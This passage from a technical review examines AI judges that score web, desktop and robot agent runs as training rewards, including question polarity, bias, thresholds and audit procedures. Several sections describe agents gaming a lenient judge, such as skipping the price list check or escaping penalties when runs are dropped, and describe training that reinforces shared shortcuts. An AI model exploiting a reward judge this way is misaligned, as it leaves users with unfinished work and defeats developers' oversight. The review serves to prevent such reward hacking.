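When errors are this strongly correlated, averaging over eight attempts reduces them about as much as averaging over 1.7 independent attempts would. The correlation was close to zero for answers whose only complication was a unit, and 0.69 for answers containing square roots. Some of the correlation may arise because the verifier errs more often on hard problems, which would make errors cluster by problem even if they were independent within each one. Xin did not separate this effect from dependence between errors within a problem.

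If a success detector's false approvals clustered as strongly, far more groups would go to waste. Under the beta-binomial, a common model of correlated yes-no outcomes, the chance that the web judge approves all eight attempts rises from 5.6% to about 31% with two labels, and from 1.8% to about 22% with three. The advantage of the three-label question also shrinks. Clustering is plausible for these judges because all eight attempts share the same task and question wording.

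But clustering also makes some errors less harmful. If the judge approves every attempt at a task, GRPO subtracts the shared reward and the agent learns nothing from them. The agent learns the wrong lesson only when the judge treats attempts at the same task differently, for instance by approving the run that hid the prices and rejecting the one that showed them. An average error rate does not distinguish these two cases.

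### Does a better judge make a better agent?

Andrade and colleagues tested judges by how much their feedback helped an agent while it worked. They did not change the agent's weights, so these are not training experiments in the usual sense. The improved judge first described how such a task is normally done, which raised its J on web runs from 0.37 to 0.55.

| Setting | No judge | Plain judge | Improved judge |
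|---|---|---|---|
| Web tasks completed (VisualWebArena) | 45% | 46% | 54% |
| Desktop tasks completed (OSWorld) | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| Robot hung the tool | 24% | 16% | 32% |

On the web tasks, the plain judge added one point and used 1.5 times as many tokens, while the improved judge added nine points and used 2.2 times as many. In 30% of the tasks, the plain judge approved flawed behaviour, so the agent had no reason to continue.

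Catching more failures doesn't fully explain the gain. When 55% of tasks fail, the plain judge catches about 47% of the failures, or 26% of all tasks. Its one-point gain in success means that only about one in 26 of those warnings led to a completed task, net of any successes the judge spoiled. The improved judge catches about 71% of failures, or 39% of all tasks, and its nine-point gain corresponds to nearly one in four. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the verdict, so the improved judge's comments may have been more useful, or the extra failures it caught may have been easier to repair.

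False rejections did little harm in this setting. The improved judge wrongly rejected the agent's work on 7.4% of all tasks, but the agent still succeeded on 6.6% and failed on only 0.8%. A wrong rejection during a run usually leads to some unnecessary checking. If the verdict were used as a training reward, the same error would withhold credit from the whole run, so a strict judge that works well for feedback during a run could be less suitable for training.

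In another experiment, the agent attempted each web task repeatedly. After each attempt, it used the judge's verdict to write a reflection on what had gone wrong, which it read before trying again. With correct verdicts from the benchmark's scripts, the success rate rose by up to 21 points after three rounds. With the plain judge, it rose minimally and soon levelled off, and with the improved judge it rose by up to 10.4 points. False approvals removed many of the chances to learn, because an agent that is told it succeeded has little to reflect on.

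The robot task had two steps, fitting a hook into a base and hanging a wrench on it. With the plain judge, the robot completed at least one step more often (78% of attempts, up from 68%) but completed both less often. Each figure comes from only 50 attempts, so 24%, 16% and 32% are 12, 8 and 16 successes, and the differences could easily be due to chance. The web result is stronger evidence because it averages three runs over 910 tasks.

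### Asking about success, about failure, or either at random

A developer could ask "did the agent succeed?" throughout training, ask "did the agent fail?" throughout and invert the answers, or let the code pick one of the two at random. The table compares these choices for two judges from earlier examples, both of which lean towards yes. The first judge has an even lean, which affects 30% of all runs. The second judge's lean matters mainly on unclear runs, and the last two columns give the average reward it assigns to a clear success and to a run with evenly balanced evidence.

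| Question | TPR, even lean | FPR, even lean | J, even lean | Reward for a clear success | Reward for an unclear run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did it succeed?" | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| "Did it fail?", inverted | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Either, at random | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

With an even lean, picking the wording at random leaves J unchanged, so the judge gets no better at telling success from failure. The choice of wording still slightly affects how fast the agent learns, because it changes the variance of the rewards. If the agent rarely succeeds, asking about failure gives the lowest variance, because this judge then approves few runs.

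Because the detector tends to answer yes on unclear runs, always asking the same question biases the reward. Asking about success adds 0.12 to the reward for every unclear run, and asking about failure subtracts 0.12. More training does not remove the bias, because the same shift applies every time. Choosing between the two questions at random for each run removes the bias on average but leaves noise.

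The trade-off between the two wordings is sharpest for a judge that always returns its most probable answer. When asked whether a run succeeded, the judge approves every unclear run, so the agent has no reason to open the price list, since a careful purchase earns the same reward of 1 as an unchecked one. When asked whether a run failed, it rejects every unclear run, including real successes that the screenshots don't prove. If the code picks one of the two questions at random for each run, an unclear run gets 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A clear success still earns twice as much on average, but two identical unclear runs in the same group can get opposite rewards. Picking the question once per group would avoid that, although each group would then have its own bias.

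If a judge leans towards yes, always asking it about failure might train a better agent than choosing the wording at random. The errors on unclear runs would then be false negatives, which only delayed training in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. The agent could also respond by making its success easier to see. Asking about success would have the same effect with a judge that leans towards no. But on tasks where screenshots can never prove success, such as playing a tune, a wording that makes the judge reject unclear runs could prevent the agent from learning at all. Choosing at random makes more sense when the developer does not know which way the judge leans, or when the lean changes from task to task.

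Random polarity is harmful if the judge misreads negation. If the two-label web judge read "fail" as "succeed", asking each question half the time would bring both its TPR and its FPR to 0.50, so J would be zero and the agent would learn nothing. If the judge approves failures because it mistakes them for successes, all three choices give the agent the same undeserved reward.

None of these training experiments changed only the polarity of the judge's question, so the comparison of the three choices relies on arithmetic and on experiments with other kinds of error.

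## Which forms of question give a steadier reward?

Asking a judge both whether the agent succeeded and whether it failed can cancel a bias towards answering "yes" or "no", but it can't correct a judge that mistakes a failure for a success. The best-tested remedy for that mistake is to have the judge write down what the task requires before it sees the attempt. Some developers instead use the probability the judge assigns to "yes", or get a description before asking for a verdict.

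### Asking both ways

The judge answers "did the agent succeed?" and "did the agent fail?" in separate calls, so that it can't copy its first answer. The code inverts the second answer to get another probability of success, and the reward can be the average of the two, (p+ + p−)/2. This equals (z + 1)/2, where z is the probability of "yes" to the first question minus the probability of "yes" to the second. Any pull toward "yes" or "no" that affects both answers equally cancels out in the subtraction.

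Averaging the success and failure questions cancels a bias toward the first option only if both questions list the options in the same order. Suppose the bias adds c to the first option's probability. If both questions end with "yes or no", this raises the probability of a success verdict under the success question and lowers it equally under the failure question. If the failure question ends with "no or yes" instead, the first option means success in both questions, and the average is too high by c.

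Neither averaging the two probabilities nor choosing between the questions at random can help if the judge misreads the run, because a mistaken belief raises both probabilities. Averaging also makes a judge useless if it reads "fail" as "succeed".

The developer could also withhold the reward when the two answers conflict. With the values used earlier to illustrate Huang's equations (m = 0.1, s = 0.2), the answers conflict on 53% of evenly balanced runs, 23% of runs at θ = 0.4 and 4% of clear successes at θ = 0.8. This rule therefore affects mostly borderline runs, although if the judge is noisy, some clear runs will also have their reward withheld.

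"Withholding" a reward when the answers conflict can mean dropping the run from the training batch or giving it a reward of 0. Suppose a judge automatically answers yes on 30% of runs, and on the rest approves 90% of successes and 20% of failures. Youden's J is 0.49 whether the developer asks one question, averages the scores from two opposite wordings, or scores conflicts as 0. If the automatic answers fall on the same runs for both wordings, dropping the conflicts raises J to 0.70 on the remaining 70% of runs.

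If conflicting runs are dropped, however, an agent that never opens the price list may have many of its runs dropped and so escape the penalty for leaving the outcome unclear. Scoring conflicts as 0 gives the agent a reason to show its work. It also applies the stricter of the two wordings, so the developer doesn't need to know whether the judge favors yes or no. But real successes go unrewarded when the screenshots can't prove them. All of these methods double the number of calls.

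### Reading the probability of "yes"

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm partly on synthetic attempts generated by a video model. A judge chose which of these attempts the robot should imitate, so a false approval would train it to imitate a failed attempt. The judge, a fine-tuned model with four billion parameters, watched 16 frames and answered whether the robot had completed the instruction. Its direct answers were too often "yes", so they accepted an attempt only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8.

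They checked the judge on 40 trajectories that they had labelled by hand. The direct answers came out as follows.

| | Judge answers yes | Judge answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 15 | 7 |
| Real failure | 8 | 10 |

The detector approved 15 of 22 successes (a TPR of 68%) and 8 of 18 failures (an FPR of 44%), which gives a J of 0.24. Guo and colleagues report that the threshold significantly reduced the number of false positives. But raising a threshold can only turn approvals into rejections, so it may also remove some of the 15 correct approvals. Each false approval removed adds 1/18 to J, and each correct approval removed subtracts 1/22. With only 18 failures, the data are compatible with an FPR from about 25% to 66%.

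The robot's average success rate over five tasks rose from 46% to 87%. The comparisons varied the training data and the learning method but not the threshold, so they don't show how much the threshold contributed.

The right threshold depends on the judge's lean. In the example with m = 0.1 and s = 0.2, the judge is more likely to answer yes than no once θ exceeds −0.1. A threshold of 0.62 moves this cut-off to 0, where the evidence is balanced, while 0.8 moves it to 0.18 and makes the judge too strict.

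A developer can also correct the scores before turning them into a probability. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, built a robot judge that scores the words "true" and "false" after reading the task and ten frames, plus the last frame from any other camera. Adding a fixed offset to each score gives

P(success) = σ((score for "true" − score for "false" + d)/T),

where d is the difference between the two offsets and σ is the function used in Huang's equations. A negative d makes the judge stricter. With T = 1, a d of −1.39 has the same effect on verdicts as *VLAW*'s threshold of 0.8. Chen fitted T on separate recordings and set it to 0.9, which makes the probabilities slightly more extreme but changes no verdict at a cut-off of 0.5.

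Chen also trained the judge on 52,598 robot episodes. The table compares the trained judge's balanced accuracy with the original model's on the same images.

| Test recordings | Number | *RoboJev* (%) | Starting model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 robot arm, all held-out runs | 268 | 95.2 | 88.1 |
| SO-101, only the two tasks absent from training | 80 | 92.5 | 91.3 |
| Unseen laboratories and robots | 459 | 78.2 | 79.4 |

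The advantage almost disappeared on new tasks and reversed slightly on new robots. On the full SO-101 set, AUROC rose from 0.979 to 0.993. Neither d nor T can change how a judge ranks runs, so the training must have caused that improvement.

The probabilities were also less reliable on unfamiliar recordings. The average gap between the predicted probability and the real success rate was 0.032 on the SO-101 arm and 0.148 on unseen laboratories and robots, so a threshold chosen for one robot may be too lenient or too strict for another. A verdict takes about 0.26 seconds, and 1,000 of them cost about $0.19 in computing time, excluding image preparation and the cost of running the service.

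Some commercial models don't reveal these probabilities. A developer could ask such a model to state its confidence, but when Andrade and colleagues fitted a curve to convert the stated scores into probabilities, the share of failures the judge caught rose only from 37% to 40%. The judge had given most runs nearly the same high score, and a curve can't separate runs with identical scores.

Using the share of "success" answers among eight attempts worked better, as described earlier, but changing the cut-off mostly traded one type of error for the other. Moving it from the fitted value to 0.5 raised the TPR from 77% to 86% and the FPR from 32% to 43%, so J barely changed.

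### Collecting a description before the verdict

Huang removed the answer options. The models read a moral dilemma with two possible courses of action and stated in their own words what they would do. A second model then recorded which course the first had chosen, or that it had made no clear commitment. The second model only had to identify a decision, which is much easier than judging the dilemma.

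Transcribers from two model families both found a decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the answer contained a decision, not which one. Changing the order or names of the transcriber's options reversed no decisions.

For each model, Huang also compared the decisions transcribed from its free-text answers with its numerical ratings of the same dilemmas and with the average from asking both ways. The median correlation was 0.87 in both cases, so three quite different methods ranked the dilemmas similarly. But a correlation ignores any constant shift, so this result alone doesn't show that the free-text answers had no overall lean.

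A judge of the phone-case run could write that the case is opaque but that the screenshots don't show whether it is the cheapest. The transcriber would then record no clear commitment, and the developer could drop the run or send it to a person. The transcription step adds one short call per run. If the judge confidently but wrongly writes that the first search result is the cheapest, the transcriber will record the mistake.

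Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, tried to prevent such mistakes by hiding the task from the model that describes the attempt. In their example, a video shows a robot folding a shirt, but they told GPT-5.3 that the robot was unfolding it and asked for a reward at each moment. GPT-5.3 wrote a program that rewarded changes between frames, so any movement counted as progress.

Their method has three steps:

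1. A model sees the task and the video and lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones.
2. Without seeing the task, a model describes the robot and the listed objects in each frame.
3. A model reads the task and the description, writes what the finished scene would look like, and estimates progress towards it as a percentage.

The researchers used a scale from −1 to 1 to measure how well the final scores ranked successful, poor and failed attempts. On their own benchmark of 54 robot attempts, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.67 with the method and 0.44 when it estimated progress in a single step. They then tested Gemini 3.7 Flash on another benchmark with parts of the method removed.

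| Parts used | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| None, a single direct request | 0.486 |
| Written success criterion | 0.561 |
| Description without the task | 0.343 |
| Description without the task, plus list of objects | 0.546 |
| Written criterion and description, no list of objects | 0.457 |
| All three | 0.626 |

The paper's text gives gains of 0.18 for the criterion and 0.26 for the full method, but according to this table they are 0.075 and 0.14.

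Hiding the task from the describer made the scores worse unless it had the list of objects, because without the list it left out relevant details. For example, a describer that wasn't given the phone-case task might mention the cart and the photographs but not the prices. The list has to include "prices" and "sort menu", along with enough irrelevant items to avoid revealing the task.

Memmel and colleagues also used the scores as a reward for a robot that had to put fruit in a bowl. Its success rate rose from 10% to 100% in about 90 minutes. With TOPReward, a method that reads the probability of the word "True", the robot's success rate ended at 5%, because TOPReward also gave high rewards to failed attempts. This is a reason not to rely on a word's probability alone, although TOPReward used a smaller model and the comparison covers one task.

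With four Gemini models, the method cost $0.015 to $0.060 per attempt and took 24 to 58 seconds. At those prices, the 43,200 verdicts in a typical *OpenWebRL* training run would cost roughly $650 to $2,600, compared with about $8 at *RoboJev*'s rate. The benefit depends on the model. With Gemini 4 Argon, the method did no better than a direct request on one benchmark, which the researchers suspect was in that model's training data. The final step also cannot recover a detail that the description omits or gets wrong, such as a gap of a few millimetres.

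### Writing the requirements before seeing the attempt

Andrade and colleagues' improved judge uses self-grounded verification, which takes two calls. In the first, the judge receives only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how people normally do such a task. For the phone-case task, it might write that one should filter for opaque cases, sort them by price and check the cheapest. In the second, the judge receives this description with the full trajectory and gives its verdict.

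The method raised the true negative rate (TNR) of all 14 judges by 8 to 25 points. The table shows the results for five of them on the web and desktop tasks combined.

| Judge | TPR (%) | TNR (%) | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96 → 92 | 40 → 65 | 0.36 → 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 → 88 | 55 → 76 | 0.49 → 0.64 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93 → 89 | 51 → 70 | 0.44 → 0.59 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92 → 89 | 44 → 54 | 0.36 → 0.43 |
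| GPT-5, thinking | 86 → 85 | 78 → 87 | 0.64 → 0.72 |

These judges became better at telling successes from failures. If they had only become stricter, they would have begun rejecting successes about as fast as they caught failures, but they rejected far fewer successes than that.

Most of the gain comes from the order of the steps. Andrade and colleagues tested several arrangements with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the web tasks.

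| Arrangement | TPR (%) | TNR (%) | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 90 | 47 | 0.37 |
| Requirements and verdict in one call | 90 | 49 | 0.39 |
| Two calls that share the judge's usual prompt | 85 | 67 | 0.52 |
| Two calls, special prompt for the requirements | 84 | 71 | 0.55 |
| Requirements from three different models | 82 | 76 | 0.58 |

When the judge could see the trajectory while writing the requirements, it tended to write ones that the agent had already met. In the phone-case run, it might count a search for "opaque phone case" as enough. Letting the judge search the web without first writing requirements didn't help (TNR of 44%), so the problem probably wasn't a lack of outside information. A weaker model could write the requirements almost as well, with a TNR of 69%.

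Writing the requirements takes one extra call with a single screenshot. They depend only on the task and its starting point, so a developer could write them once and reuse them for every attempt in a group. This would also hold all the attempts to the same standard.

Some of the rejected "successes" were lucky runs that the benchmark's scripts passed even though the agent never checked that it had found the cheapest item. Other rejections were mistakes. In one task, the user would have accepted an answer from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the judge required the cheapest option across both states. A short list of written requirements can therefore add a condition that the user never set.

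The judge still approved 29% of failed web runs. Many of the remaining errors came from misreading images, such as miscounting objects. Andrade and colleagues didn't reverse the question here, so the results show that the verdicts were more accurate, but not whether they depended less on wording.

### Training on many wordings

A developer could instead train the judge to ignore wording by showing it the same run with many questions. *RoboInter* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could support this. The team annotated 230,000 robot episodes and turned the annotations into 29 kinds of question, including true-or-false questions about whether a task succeeded and whether a next step is possible. In the paper's examples, one multiple-choice question about the path of the robot's gripper is phrased in several ways.

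Training on these data raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on true-or-false planning questions from 60.5% to 93.0%. These figures don't measure consistency, because a model that answers 7% of questions wrongly under each of two wordings could contradict itself on anywhere from 0% to 14% of them.

To reduce a judge's bias toward one answer, the training data would also have to include questions about both success and failure for each run, so that half of the correct answers are "yes" whatever the outcome. The SuccessVQA data doesn't do this. Training takes far more resources than asking a second question, and *RoboJev*'s results on unfamiliar robots are a reason to retest the judge wherever it will be used.

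### Auditing a question before training

Suppose a developer has 200 labelled runs of the phone-case task, half of them successes. The failures should include near misses, such as an opaque case that isn't the cheapest, because obvious failures would hide most effects of wording. The audit has four steps:

1. State in the prompt that anything short of full completion is a failure.
2. Ask about success and about failure in separate calls, with the options listed once as "yes or no" and once as "no or yes".
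3. Ask each of the four versions twice, with the same settings as in training. This takes 1,600 calls, less than 4% of the number in a typical *OpenWebRL* run.
4. Count the approved successes and failures under each version, and the yes-yes and no-no pairs among the successes and among the failures.

The made-up results below are from the first round of answers. For the failure question, "approved" means that the judge answered no.

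| Question | Options | Successes approved (of 100) | Failures approved (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Did it succeed?" | yes or no | 92 | 48 |
| "Did it succeed?" | no or yes | 90 | 44 |
| "Did it fail?" | yes or no | 80 | 30 |
| "Did it fail?" | no or yes | 82 | 34 |

With "yes" first, the judge approves 70% of all runs when asked about success and 55% when asked about failure, so b is 0.15. With "no" first, b is 0.09. The average, 0.12, is the part that doesn't depend on order. Position shifts b by only 0.03 either way, so swapping the options would fix very little.

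Suppose the judge contradicts itself on 40 of the 200 reversed pairs with "yes" first. On successes it gives 14 yes-yes pairs and 2 no-no pairs, and on failures it gives 21 and 3. Yes-yes pairs are more common in both groups, which suggests that the judge leans towards yes rather than misreading "fail". If repeating an identical question changes the answer on only 4% of runs, noise can't explain a contradiction rate of 20%.

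Asking about failure lowers the false positive rate by 18 points, give or take about 9, from 48% to 30%. It also lowers the true positive rate from 92% to 80%. The developer can now compare ways of combining the two answers.

| Rule, with "yes" first | TPR (%) | FPR (%) | Youden's J | Runs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only about success | 92 | 48 | 0.44 | 200 |
| Average the two verdicts | 86 | 39 | 0.47 | 200 |
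| Score conflicts as 0 | 78 | 27 | 0.51 | 200 |
| Drop conflicts | 93 | 36 | 0.57 | 160 |

For the averaging rule, the first two columns give the average reward for successes and for failures.

The judge approves 27 failures under both questions, so no combination of the two answers will catch them. The developer could have the judge write the requirements before answering, and then repeat the audit, because a new prompt can change the judge's lean toward yes or no.

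The developer should also check what those 27 runs have in common, such as an unopened price list, because training can reinforce a shared shortcut even when J looks good. The agent's behaviour will change as it learns, so the developer should label a fresh sample of runs during training and audit the question again. They should do the same whenever the provider updates the judge.
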